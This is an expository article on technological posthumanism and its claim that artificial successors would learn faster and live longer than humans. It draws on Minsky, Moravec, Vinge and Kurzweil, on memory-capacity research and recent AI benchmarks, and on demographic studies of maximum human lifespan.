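# Technological posthumanism and the claim that our successors will learn far faster and live far longer than humans

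## What is claimed, and by whom?

Technological posthumanism is the view that artificial intelligences will replace humans as the carriers of evolution and progress. A small group of scientists and inventors has argued for it since the mid-1980s. One of their arguments is that humans learn slowly and die after a few decades of work, while artificial minds might escape both limits. If these minds learned faster, kept what they learned for longer and used some of it to improve themselves, small gains could compound into changes greater than anyone can now foresee.

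Krüger (2021), in *“The Singularity is near!” Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*, distinguishes technological posthumanism from transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to extend their own lives and abilities. Many writers would call both transhumanism, but Oliver Krüger, a scholar of religion at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, thinks they differ in history and content. Transhumanism grew up in California in the 1960s around figures such as the futurist Fereidoun Esfandiary and Robert Ettinger, an advocate of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later). The technological posthumanists came out of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in organisms and machines, and Krüger finds no reference to the transhumanist movement in their work before the early 2000s. Transhumanists focus on improving human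 beings with smart drugs, diets and prostheses, whereas technological posthumanists focus on machines that improve themselves. Humans may also gain immortality in a virtual habitat, but Krüger calls that "a welcome side effect".

The line between posthumanism and transhumanism is less clear than this suggests. Ray Kurzweil, whom Krüger counts as a posthumanist, has also co-written two books of health advice for readers who hope to live forever, which looks like a transhumanist project by Krüger's own test. Ferrando (2013), in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, Antihumanism, Metahumanism, and New Materialisms*, classifies mind uploading as transhumanist, alongside cryonics. Still, the two movements differ over who carries progress forward in the long run, and an argument about our successors' learning speed and lifespan depends on that difference.

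Critical posthumanism examines the concept of "the human" and, unlike technological posthumanism, does not forecast what will succeed us. It came out of postmodern philosophy and the feminist literary criticism of the 1990s. According to Ferrando, Western thought set humans above other animals and then set some humans above others, so that women and slaves, for instance, were only marginally counted as human. *Un Learning to Be Human* (2024) says that critical posthumanism continues, and in many respects radicalises, poststructuralism, a body of theory that questions fixed notions such as identity. Ferrando rejects the outcome that technological posthumanists expect, arguing that overcoming the primacy of humans should not mean replacing it with another primacy, such as that of machines.

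### The four proponents

Krüger names Hans Moravec, Marvin Minsky, Frank Tipler and Ray Kurzweil as the main proponents.

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, came closest to writing a manifesto. The preface to his *Mind Children* (1988) describes a "postbiological" world in which cultural change has swept away the human race and its artificial offspring have usurped its place. The book also describes a procedure for uploading, or copying a mind into a computer, in which a machine scans the brain and the person continues as a simulation in the computer's memory. According to Krüger, Moravec was the first scientist to describe how such virtual immortality might work.

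Five years later, Moravec (1993) sounded milder. In *The Age of Robots*, he describes a future in which ordinary humans stay on Earth in a long, comfortable retirement, funded by taxes on fully automated companies. The growth happens in space, among beings he calls "Exes". Some are ex-humans, who gave up their legal standing as humans in return for the freedom to rebuild themselves. Others are ex-companies, automated divisions whose parent firms have failed. The two kinds swap design tips until it is hard to tell which origin each had. A successor, then, is an artificial or uploaded mind that takes over the role humans now play in producing knowledge and shaping the world, and it may once have been a person. Moravec writes that whether humanity has by then produced a successor or turned itself into something new depends on one's point of view.

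Minsky (1927–2016), a co-founder of the MIT Media Lab and Kurzweil's teacher, contributed the premise that a human being is a kind of information-processing machine. His books include *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967) and *The Society of Mind*, but his clearest statement on succession is a magazine essay. *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994) starts from health and ageing and ends with people replacing every part of their bodies and brains. Minsky rejects the question of whether machines will replace us. He sees little sense in thinking in terms of "us" and "them", and prefers Moravec's phrase "mind-children". He concludes that robots will inherit the earth, but that they will be our children. He therefore fits awkwardly in Krüger's class, since in his account the humans who improve themselves and the machines that succeed them are the same beings.

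Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, argues from cosmology. He co-wrote *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986) with John Barrow, and in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) he claims that once the sun has burned out, humans can survive only as virtual beings in gigantic computers. He claims that history then runs towards an "Omega Point", which he identifies with God, where the total amount of information processing becomes infinite. He sees the rise of machine intelligence as a small event on the way to that point.

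Kurzweil, an inventor who joined Google as a director of engineering in 2012, made the idea famous, above all with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Two earlier books, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), led up to it. He adds a supposed "law of accelerating returns", under which progress is exponential and the exponent itself grows. He expects humans to merge with their machines, so "replacement" describes his view only loosely.

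These four argue from different premises. Krüger points out that Tipler reasons backwards from the goal of the cosmos, while Moravec and Kurzweil extend past trends in computing. Tipler's argument requires that the universe be closed, meaning that it eventually collapses, and that humanity be the only intelligent life in it. A reader who doubts either condition can reject Tipler's argument but would still have to answer the other three.

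### The argument in six steps

Put in order, the claim about learning and lifespan looks like this:

1. Artificial successors to humans are possible.
2. They would learn faster than humans.
3. They would last longer than humans.
4. Their small improvements would compound.
5. The total change would be very large.
6. It would be too large for us to foresee.

This reconstruction collects claims from authors who wrote for different purposes. In his essay, Minsky argues mainly for steps 1 to 3. Moravec comes nearest to holding all six, though he is vague about the last. The main source for step 6 is the mathematician and science-fiction author Vernor Vinge, who is not one of Krüger's four. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge argues that once greater-than-human intelligence exists, our present models of the future will be useless.

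Everything else in the list depends on step 1, which Minsky defends from the makeup of the brain. A person's identity, on his view, consists of knowledge and processes, and networks of nerve cells embody most of that knowledge. He argues that copying these networks would not require copying every molecule, because living systems have evolved so that each part works regardless of most details of its smaller parts. A copy should need only enough of each part's function to produce its important effects on the others. He thinks the size of the job is manageable, since a million construction machines, each building a thousand parts a second, could assemble a machine of a trillion parts in about seventeen minutes. (Elsewhere in the essay he puts the number of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, at about a hundred trillion, which would take a little over a day.) But no such construction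 machines existed, and neither did the knowledge of how each synapse behaves, which Minsky calls "no small requirement".

Moravec argued from engineering. He compared the retina, which he calls the best understood major circuit in the human nervous system, with computer-vision programs that detect edges and motion, and concluded that a computer needs about a billion calculations a second to match it. Scaling up gave him ten trillion a second for the whole brain. He expected the software to come from robotics, which would repeat the evolution of animal minds by adding abilities to machines a few at a time. One circuit is weak evidence for an extrapolation by a factor of ten thousand. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge describes, most participants sided with Moravec on hardware, but a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed. If so, the computers of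 the day might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion.

There are also objections in principle to machine sapience. Vinge cites widely respected ones by the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, and grants that if either is right, the singularity may never come. Minsky says every such argument assumes the existence of the undetectable "magical spark" that it claims to prove, but his essay does not rebut any of them in detail. Yet the six steps could survive his being wrong about consciousness, since a machine with no inner life might still learn, store what it learned and design a better machine. The objection is more serious for uploading. If the simulation feels nothing, it is hard to say that the person has survived, and humans would have no share in the promised immortality even if their successors flourished. Moravec also imagines one copy of a person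 staying on Earth while a bolder copy emigrates, but he does not explain which of them the original person should expect to be.

Learning speed, the subject of step 2, is how much a learner gains and retains per unit of calendar time. It can rise because the learner has better sample efficiency, needing less experience or data to reach a given level of skill, or because its mind runs faster. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would pass through a thousand years of subjective time (time measured by how much thinking a mind does) in one calendar year, even if it needed as much practice as a human to learn the violin. Minsky emphasizes raw speed and imagines mind-children that think a million times faster than people. Moravec says more loosely that intelligent machinery will escape "the slow pace of human learning". Vinge doubts that speed alone is enough. He calls a human-equivalent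 mind on a fast clock only "weakly" superhuman, and asks whether a thousand years of life as a dog, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. In his terms, "strong" superhumanity would take a mind that is better as well as faster.

In step 3, lasting longer need not mean lasting forever. The useful measure is the hazard rate, the chance that a being which exists at the start of a year dies or is destroyed before the year ends. In adult humans that chance rises steeply with age. A machine with replaceable parts might avoid this rise but still face accidents, enemies and bad decisions. Proponents promise different things. Minsky wants people to decide how long they live, with immortality as an option. Kurzweil says that we will live as long as we want, which he considers subtly different from living forever. Moravec calls the world of the Exes a "land of immortals", but many of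 them perish. Some miscalculate, some choose to die, and stronger neighbours eat those that fall behind. Speed doesn't guarantee a long life either, and Vinge guessed that a merely fast mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time.

Step 4 does not follow from steps 2 and 3. Compounding is growth in which each gain is proportional to the level already reached, but a quick and long-lived learner could instead add the same fixed amount every year for ever. If that amount is 1 per cent of its starting level, the learner doubles its level in a century. If it gains 1 per cent of its current level each year, it reaches about 2.7 times its starting level in the same period, and the gap keeps widening. So compounding requires that what successors learn makes them better at learning or at building further successors. Moravec supplies that link by having robots of human competence design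 the robots that follow them. So did the statistician I. J. Good, whose 1965 phrase "intelligence explosion" describes a runaway process in which machines design ever better machines.

The word "small" in step 4 fits Moravec's robots better than his Exes. The robots gain their abilities a few at a time in the lead-up to the succession. Much larger improvements may follow it, because he expects deliberate redesign to allow the Exes radical leaps that no animal lineage could make, such as a sudden switch to iron skeletons or silicon neurons.

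Kurzweil, Vinge and Moravec also describe the scale of the change in step 5 differently. Kurzweil measures it by intelligence, and expects non-biological intelligence to become trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence. Vinge compares the change with the rise of human life on Earth. Moravec describes a physical end state, in which thinking machinery has turned coarse matter into "fine-grained purposeful thought". Kurzweil's number may be the most precise of these descriptions, but it is the least informative about how life would differ, since a vast increase in computing power could in principle leave much of the world as it was.

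### The singularity and von Neumann's remark

The endpoint of this argument is usually called the "singularity". In mathematics, the word means a point at which a function stops behaving regularly, as 1/*x* does at zero. In cosmology, it means the state of matter, space and time in a black hole or at the Big Bang. Vinge applied the word to technology in a 1983 magazine column, comparing the arrival of superhuman intelligence to the centre of a black hole. He later added a comparison to the event horizon, the boundary past which outside observers cannot see.

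In its technological sense, the singularity is a supposed point at which change becomes too fast or too deep for humans to follow or predict. Kurzweil and Vinge disagree about how to define it. Kurzweil's short definition, as Krüger quotes it, is a period of change so rapid and so deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed" (step 5). Vinge's definition, "a point where our models must be discarded" (step 6), concerns what people can know. His claim can be stated more exactly in terms of a prediction horizon, which is how far ahead forecasts of a given kind remain better than chance or a simple baseline. Vinge's claim is then that no forecast made by humans before the singularity has a horizon that reaches past it. Moravec makes a weaker claim. He writes of the Exes that "My imagination balks," but still describes their ecology, parasites and moral constitutions at some length.

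Later writers have named the mathematician John von Neumann as a predecessor of both men. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir for the American Mathematical Society, his friend Stanisław Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation between them about the ever accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Beyond it, human affairs as we know them could not continue.

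According to Krüger, post- and transhumanists now treat von Neumann as the originator of the concept, but this attribution deserves some caution. The words are Ulam's, and he does not date the conversation or say which of the two men introduced the idea. Just before the remark, he quotes von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science, so the passage is hardly triumphant. Ulam does not mention thinking machines at this point, and Vinge himself observes that von Neumann seems to have had normal technical progress in mind, not superhuman intellect. The remark is an early version of step 5 without the successors. It is not clearly a version of step 6, because human affairs could cease to continue as we know them and still take a course that somebody had predicted.

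## Would artificial successors learn faster than humans?

Minsky argues that artificial successors would learn faster than humans, and he starts from how slowly people learn. He cites the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who reviewed memory experiments at Bell Communications Research and found that people learn, and later remember, no more than about 2 bits per second for any extended period. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.) Someone who kept this up for 12 hours a day would gain 86,400 bits a day and about three billion in 100 years. That is roughly 400 megabytes, less than a compact disc held when Minsky wrote. Memorizing the complete works of Shakespeare at the same rate would take at least four years.

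He bases his million-fold speed-up for mind-children on the fact that events in computer chips already happen millions of times faster than events in brain cells. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so such a mind would experience a year of thought in about half a minute and a human lifetime of thought in an hour.

Landauer's figure measures how much stays in memory, while the factor of a million refers to how fast a machine's parts switch. A machine could surpass us in either one without the other. It could also learn faster by needing fewer examples (better sample efficiency) or by copying what another machine has learned, neither of which Minsky's numbers cover. The evidence is much stronger for some of these four advantages than for others.

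### How much people take in

*How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) estimates how much information a normal adult retains from experience. Earlier estimates counted nerve impulses or synapses, so they depended on guesses about how the brain uses them. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains that Landauer instead treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and compared the information that went in with the information that came out.

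Landauer drew on experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or heard words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. Minutes or days later, the experimenters tested them, often with multiple-choice questions that even a vague memory would help to answer. Many of the experiments also tested a group that had never encountered the material, which showed how many answers an intelligent person could guess. Landauer took the difference between the groups, divided it by the time allowed for study, and got close to 2 bits per second for every kind of material.

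Landauer also estimated how much people store from how well they recognise pictures. His model gives each picture a random code, and errors occur when two pictures get the same code, so the error rate indicates how long the codes must be. According to *Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood*, a later team applied the model to adults who had picked the right picture 93 per cent of the time, and calculated 13.8 bits per picture. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, note that this falls within Landauer's range of 10 to 14 bits, and that all his methods pointed to a lifetime total of the order of a billion bits. Minsky's three billion is of the same order, though unlike Landauer he did not account for forgetting.

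The agreement between methods is reassuring, but they all measure what people can show on a test. Merkle thinks the estimate is probably good only to within a factor of ten, and points out that Landauer did not measure the bit rate of learning to ride a bicycle. Minsky admits that the experiments do not much resemble real life, and says only that he sees no reason why painting or skiing should escape a similar limit. Landauer's reply to a published critique, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988), raises a further difficulty in its title. Minsky's argument depends on a limit to what people can retain, but if 2 bits per second is what they do retain, a brain might be able to retain more.

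Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that an English-speaking adult has learned about 12.5 million bits of information about the language, most of it word meanings. Over 18 years, that averages nearly 2,000 bits a day, which someone learning at Landauer's rate would acquire in about 16 minutes. The estimate could be several times too high or too low, but it suggests that a child spends most of the day learning other things or learning well below Landauer's rate.

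Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. In their simplest example, an advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes this quantity as how much uncertainty a person can eliminate each second about the outcome of a task. For typing, it includes which key a person presses but not slight differences in how hard they press it. Rates for other activities run from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so the figure of 10 is an order-of-magnitude estimate.

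Throughput and retention are different quantities, so this does not correct Landauer. A typist can copy a page at 10 bits per second and remember none of it. The two come closest in memory sports, where one record holder recalled 1,467 binary digits after five minutes of study (4.9 bits per second) and another took 12.74 seconds to memorise the order of a pack of cards (17.7 bits per second), with recall about five minutes later. But these are champions tested after short delays, whereas some of the people in Landauer's experiments were tested days later. Even at 10 bits per second, day and night for a century, a person would take in only about 30 billion bits, or just under 4 gigabytes.

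Zheng and Meister address the objection that people absorb a great deal without being able to report it. They cite an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and their visual circuits partly reorganised to suit. If the kittens learned perfectly that edges come in a 40-degree range of orientations instead of the full 180, they would have gained log₂(180/40), or about two bits. This answers the objection well for the statistics of visual scenes, which are much the same everywhere in the field of view, but less well for a craft or an accent, where far more details matter.

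### Faster processing and larger memories

Minsky infers the speed of a mind from the speed of its components, which assumes that the machine has as much working in parallel as a brain does. Brain cells are slow, but an enormous number of them work at once. A computer with the ten trillion calculations a second that Moravec attributes to a whole brain would think at human speed, however fast its transistors switched. To think a million times faster, it would need ten million trillion usefully organised calculations a second. The factor of a million therefore applies to a machine as parallel as a brain and as fast as a chip, which Minsky expected nanotechnology to provide.

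In narrow tasks, machines are already faster than humans. Zheng and Meister mention that organisers of tournaments in StarCraft, a fast strategy game, let programs play against humans only after slowing the programs to a rate of action that humans can sustain. They also argue that human thought is strictly serial, so that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, and a machine need not share that restriction. They expect machines to drive with "cognition at kilobits/s", a hundred or more times the human rate, which is a large factor but far below a million. They expect machines to excel at every human task because computing power doubles every two years, but more computing power speeds up what a machine can already do and does not by itself supply skills it lacks.

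Machines can surpass humans even more easily in memory size, but that advantage matters less. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's synapses could hold about 50 terabytes, some ten thousand times more than anyone ever learns or inherits. If that is right, people's ability to take in information limits their learning long before storage does. Landauer speculated that flexible and creative recall depends on having far more hardware than stored content. If so, a machine that packed its memories tightly might store more than a person but be able to do less with what it stored.

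A fair comparison would give a machine Landauer's test, which uses new material, tests memory after a delay, corrects for guessing and divides the result by study time. The machine would almost certainly win, at least for facts. After a few months of training, a large language model can answer questions on more subjects than one person could study in a lifetime. But thousands of chips share that training, so the bits gained per second of calendar time depend on how many chips the developer can afford as well as on how well the model learns. Most of the learning also happens before the model goes into use.

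### Learning from fewer examples

Humans have usually had better sample efficiency than AI systems, meaning they need less data to learn the same thing. A child hears between two and seven million words a year, or fewer than 100 million by the age of 13. Meta trained its 2024 language model, Llama 3, on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), around a hundred thousand times as much.

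That ratio exaggerates the gap. Llama 3 also learned programming languages, case law and much chemistry from its training text, none of which a 13-year-old needs to speak. The child also learns by seeing, touching and talking with people, and starts with a brain that evolution has shaped.

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition language researchers started in 2023, removes some of this unfairness by limiting models to about as much language as a child encounters. Entrants train their models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track, much of it transcribed speech. The organisers test the models on grammar and language understanding. Alex Warstadt and colleagues found that the first round's winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words, though the competition's tests leave out most of what people want from a large model. Presenting easy text before hard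 text, as one might with a child, mostly did not help.

In the second round, in 2024, the best of 31 entries was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in gaps. No entry that learned from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' baseline models, which counts against the idea that children do well mainly because they can see. Michael Hu and colleagues also found that entries which used more computation in training tended to score higher, and for the 2025 round the organisers limited entrants to ten passes over the text. A model can therefore make up for scarce data by going over it repeatedly, and a faster machine can make more passes in the same time. Minsky's raw speed would improve sample efficiency somewhat in this case, though presumably with shrinking returns once the model has learned most of what it can from the text.

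Children are unusually good at learning language, but the test described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) avoids language and measures how efficiently a player learns an unfamiliar environment. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few controls. Nobody explains what the controls do or what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones. The designers allowed only very basic prior knowledge, such as that objects persist and that things fall, and excluded letters, numbers and cultural conventions. They also ran random players for a million steps to check that nobody could beat the later levels by luck.

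The score compares the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline. Thinking and internal use of software tools don't count as actions. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the machine takes *a*, the machine scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, capped slightly above 1, and later levels count for more. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets a quarter of the credit. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written before the release, expressed the hope that this scoring would allow the first formal comparison of human and machine learning efficiency.

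Human testers could solve every environment, though not necessarily every tester solved them all. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent under the scoring in the April revision of the foundation's paper. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16 per cent, as the foundation reported in "Claude Opus 5". In September, the foundation's page "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3" reported 62.7 per cent for that model on the standard harness, the software that connects every developer's model to the games in the same way. A machine that finished every level would get that score if it took about 26 per cent more actions than the baseline on each one.

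*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best system scored 12.58 per cent in a July 2025 preview, which more than 1,200 people also played. This earlier score is not comparable with the later ones because the preview used a smaller set of games.

The rise within six months is striking, but it is hard to say how much of it is better learning. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) found that performance also depended on how a game was presented. Given the opening level of one game as a table of numbers, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used 200 to 300 actions and still failed. It needed 12 to 24 when given a picture of the same board, and 6 when it could also write its own search programs, against a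 human baseline of about 10. Banwait ran only one trial in each format, so the numbers are only suggestive. If they hold up, the very low early scores partly reflected how badly models read a grid, which the designers had not meant to test.

Banwait's own system, one of the newest entries, scored 16.53 on the hidden games of the public competition. It uses a model with openly available weights and runs on a single graphics processor, with a nine-hour limit and no network access. The first interim winner scored 1.21 under the same limits. Banwait also lists several scores near 100 from larger systems, but their makers reported these themselves, using games that anyone can practise.

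A more general worry is that models may have practised on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that developers' models had absorbed its two earlier benchmarks. A Gemini model, for example, used the correct colour code for the puzzles without having been told it. Developers could likewise generate thousands of games resembling ARC-AGI-3 and train models on them. Because the test games are hidden, direct memorisation is unlikely, but a model that has practised on a thousand similar games is not learning from scratch. Adult humans also bring prior experience, so the comparison still has some value. The results undermine the idea that machines must always need far more experience than people in an unfamiliar setting, but they are a weak guide to settings with thousands of possible actions, no move count and no resets.

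### Copying what one machine has learned

The fourth advantage is that identical copies of a neural network can pool what they learn, and humans have nothing comparable. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has made the case for this advantage in lectures since 2023. A neural network stores what it knows in its weights, numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. A developer can run a thousand copies with identical weights, show each copy different data, and compute how that data should change the weights. The developer then averages the changes and applies the result to all thousand copies, so each one benefits from data it never saw.

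Brains cannot do this because no two are wired alike. The strength of a connection in one brain is useless to another, which may not have the corresponding connection. People have to pass on knowledge by talking and demonstrating, while the learner adjusts until his or her own behaviour is right. By Minsky's numbers, a listener who retains 2 bits per second for 12 hours a day would need a century to absorb what someone else learned in a century, about three billion bits. A home network running at 100 megabits per second would transfer the same amount in about half a minute.

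Large models are already usually trained with this kind of pooling, so it doesn't depend on forecasts about future hardware. Moravec proposed something similar in 1993, in which supercomputers would do the learning for the first household robots and owners would download the results.

Pooling what copies learn has limits. The copies must share a design and stay closely in step, because averaging two networks that have drifted far apart usually produces one that does neither job well. Models from rival companies have to learn from each other's outputs, which is closer to how people learn from one another. Pooling also does not reduce the total amount of experience required. If a skill takes a thousand hours of driving, a thousand cars can collect those hours in one, which makes learning a thousand times faster in calendar time but leaves sample efficiency unchanged. This speedup requires that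 the hours can run in parallel and that the copies have different experiences, since a thousand copies that read the same book gain little more than one copy would.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) imagines machines that copy and edit their own code, perhaps thousands of times an hour, so that several generations pass within minutes while a human generation takes decades. But an edit may not be an improvement, so each new version has to be tested, and in many fields testing is the slowest step.

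### Waiting for the world

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, objected to Kurzweil's forecasts in a 2008 essay, "Thinkism". He argued that no intelligence could work out how the body functions or ages just by thinking about what is already known, because much of what it needs is not known yet. Someone has to run the experiments, and faster thinking does not make cells divide faster. A clinical trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years.

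Suppose thinking takes up a share *f* of a research project's time, and waiting for experiments and other outside events takes up the rest. If thinking becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes 1/(1 − *f* + *f*/*s*) times faster, a formula computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If *s* is a million, the project becomes just under twice as fast when thinking takes half of the time, and just under ten times as fast when it takes nine-tenths. Much larger gains are possible only when there is almost no waiting, as in pure mathematics. AI research is an intermediate case, since its experiments run on computers but can still take months.

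Minsky's own scenario has the same problem. He imagines an assembly machine that copies itself in one week, which would give a billion copies in less than a year. To a mind running a million times faster than ours, that first week would feel like about 19,000 years.

ARC-AGI-3 can't show how quickly an artificial successor would learn in a laboratory, because nothing in its games changes until the player moves. The player can think for as long as it likes between moves, and each move takes effect at once. In a laboratory, a culture keeps growing or dying while the researcher thinks, and the result of the next step may take months to arrive.

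Artificial successors might learn faster by replacing physical experiments with simulations. Moravec predicted that third-generation robots, which he dated to 2020–2030, would do much of their trial and error in simulation. Before attempting a new task, such a robot would rehearse it many times in a fast internal model of its surroundings. It would then probably succeed at its first physical attempt, whereas the previous generation would have to make all its mistakes in real life.

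Moravec expected the internal model, or simulator, to rely on thousands of learned rules about how things behave, such as how likely a given grip is to lift a given object. He thought calculating the everyday world from basic physics would still be beyond the computers of 2010. The rules would come from the working experience of real robots, and people would probably have to supervise a large effort to collect it. Rehearsal is therefore quick only after robots have slowly gathered the experience it depends on. A simulator can let a robot practise with ten thousand cups, and it may reveal unnoticed consequences of known rules. But it cannot predict that a new drug will damage the liver if nobody has yet learned what makes a drug do that.

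The other reply is that successors could run trials in parallel, which would let them test more options at once. A breeder with a thousand plots can compare a thousand varieties of wheat in one season. But if each cross depends on the results of the last, ten rounds of breeding still take ten seasons, however many plots there are.

Such a sequence gets shorter when researchers learn more from each result, so that four rounds achieve what would otherwise take ten. In slow fields, this sample efficiency matters more than speed of thought. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, accepts most of Kelly's point in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024). He still expects advanced AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, partly because he thinks better researchers would invent better methods and waste fewer experiments. Amodei's company sells the technology,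 but even he forecasts a speedup of only about ten times, compared with Minsky's factor of a million.

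## Would they live longer, and keep learning if they did?

A learner that has to wait for results can partly make up for the delay by living longer. A scientist whose experiments take ten years each can finish about four in a career, one after another. A mind that worked for a thousand years could finish a hundred, using what it learned from each to plan the next. But it would have to survive that long and still learn as well from the hundredth experiment as from the first.

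### Why human lives are short

Minsky's first explanation is natural selection. The number of a person's descendants grows exponentially with the number of generations, so genes spread fastest when their carriers reproduce early. Selection does little to preserve adults once they have finished raising their young. Minsky adds that it may favour offspring who do not have to compete with living parents, which could allow genes that cause death to accumulate. One Mediterranean octopus, for example, stops eating after it spawns and starves to death, but removing a certain gland makes it keep eating and live twice as long.

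Biologists still accept that selection weakens with age, but they have largely given up the idea that animals age to make room for their young. The structural biologist Venki Ramakrishnan, in *Will we ever achieve immortality?* (2026), describes ageing as a side effect of trade-offs. A mouse that will probably starve or be killed by a predator gains little by putting energy into a durable body, and a gene that speeds up growth in youth can spread even if it does harm later. The balance of these trade-offs differs between species. Bowhead whales and Greenland sharks live for centuries, whereas Minsky knew of no record of an animal reaching 200.

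His second explanation is that errors accumulate. Every cell runs thousands of chemical processes, each of which sometimes makes a random mistake. Bodies have many ways to correct mistakes, but each works on a specific type, and together they cannot catch everything. To repair larger-scale damage, a body would need a catalogue of which types of cells belong where, and Minsky points out that genes contain no such catalogue. Many computers, by contrast, keep spare copies of their most critical programs and routinely check that these are intact.

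Minsky is less convincing on why no animal evolved a similar scheme. He thinks that such thorough error correction would have stopped mutation and left an animal's descendants unable to adapt. But descendants inherit only the DNA in eggs and sperm, so an animal could in principle repair its heart perfectly and still pass on mutations. Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues (2026), in *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan*, note that mutation rates are lower in eggs and sperm than in the rest of the body, the opposite of what we would expect if Minsky were right. They think errors persist because perfect maintenance would take time and resources away from growth and other functions. This does not weaken his conclusion, because if animals lack a master copy only for want of resources, a machine with plenty of energy could have one.

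### The dispute over a maximum human age

Minsky claimed that centuries of better health care had raised the average human lifespan but left the maximum at about 115 years. Dong, Milholland and Vijg (2016), in *Evidence for a limit to human lifespan*, reached a similar view from global demographic data. They found that improvements in survival tailed off after age 100 and that the age at death of the world's oldest person had not risen since the 1990s. The record holder, Jeanne Calment, died in France in 1997 at 122. According to Montefiore Einstein's *Maximum Human Lifespan Has Already Been Reached, Einstein Researchers Conclude* (2016), the team considered her a statistical outlier and calculated that the chance of anyone in the world reaching 125 in a given year was less than 1 in 10,000.

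Jan Vijg went further, telling The New York Times (2016) that "Humans will never get older than 115." Taken literally, this was already false, because Emma Morano of Italy was 116 at the time. Kane Tanaka of Japan later reached 119, but nobody since Calment has lived past 120.

The supposed decline in record ages since 1995 also depends heavily on Calment, which makes it poor evidence for a biological limit. *The dynamic upper limit of human lifespan*, a critique from 2017, reports that the decline is statistically significant with her in the data (p = 0.03) and disappears without her (p = 0.9). Over the same period, ages at death rose among people ranked just below each year's oldest.

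In *The Plateau of Human Mortality*, Barbi, Lagona and colleagues (2018) followed a larger group, all 3,836 people in Italy who were 105 or older between 2009 and 2015, and checked their ages against official certificates. Among Italian women born in 1904, the mortality rate rose by about 11 per cent with each year of age between 65 and 80, but it was practically flat beyond 105. At that plateau, the chance of dying each year was 47.5 per cent and remaining life expectancy was about 1.55 years. The plateau was also slightly lower for people born later, so the team concluded that a limit to human lifespan, if one exists, is not yet in view.

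The risk of death can be very high even if it stops rising with age. At the Italian rate, only about one 105-year-old in 58,000 would reach Calment's age, and one in ten million would reach 130. Researchers who believe in a limit and those who doubt it therefore make nearly the same prediction about whether anyone will soon turn 130. Individuals may also still be ageing during the plateau. Barbi and colleagues think selective survival is an important part of the explanation. The frailest people die first, which can hold down the average risk among those who remain even while each person's own risk keeps rising. *Comment on “The plateau of human mortality”* uses the same Italian data to argue that lifespans cannot go much beyond 122 years unless medicine changes the rate of ageing.

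More recent studies have concentrated on averages. In 2024, S. Jay Olshansky of the University of Illinois Chicago (UIC) and colleagues examined the world's longest-living populations. Their main finding, reported in UIC's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, was that life expectancy at birth had risen by only six and a half years since 1990. Maximum lifespan had not changed, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024). Unless medicine can slow ageing considerably, Olshansky's team expects at most 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men to reach 100, according to sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert*.

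Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (2026), found that the slowdown across 450 regions of Western Europe was sharpest in places that were already behind. In the bottom tenth of regions, men gained 129 days of life expectancy a year in the 1990s and 59 in the 2010s. In the top tenth, men's gain fell only from 90 days to 77. They call progress in these leading regions "remarkably stable", which seems generous given that women's gain there fell from 60 days to 44. Max Planck Society's *Cohort life expectancy is no longer rising as quickly* (2025) describes a forecast by six methods, all of which show that people born between 1939 and 2000 will not live to 100 on average. These findings are consistent with Minsky's view that a much longer life will require more than ordinary medicine.

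### A mind that does not age

Efimov and colleagues calculated how long people would live if they did not age. They took the death rate of Swiss 30-year-olds and held it constant for life. Half of the population would still be alive after 1,759 years, although accidents, infections and drugs would eventually kill everyone.

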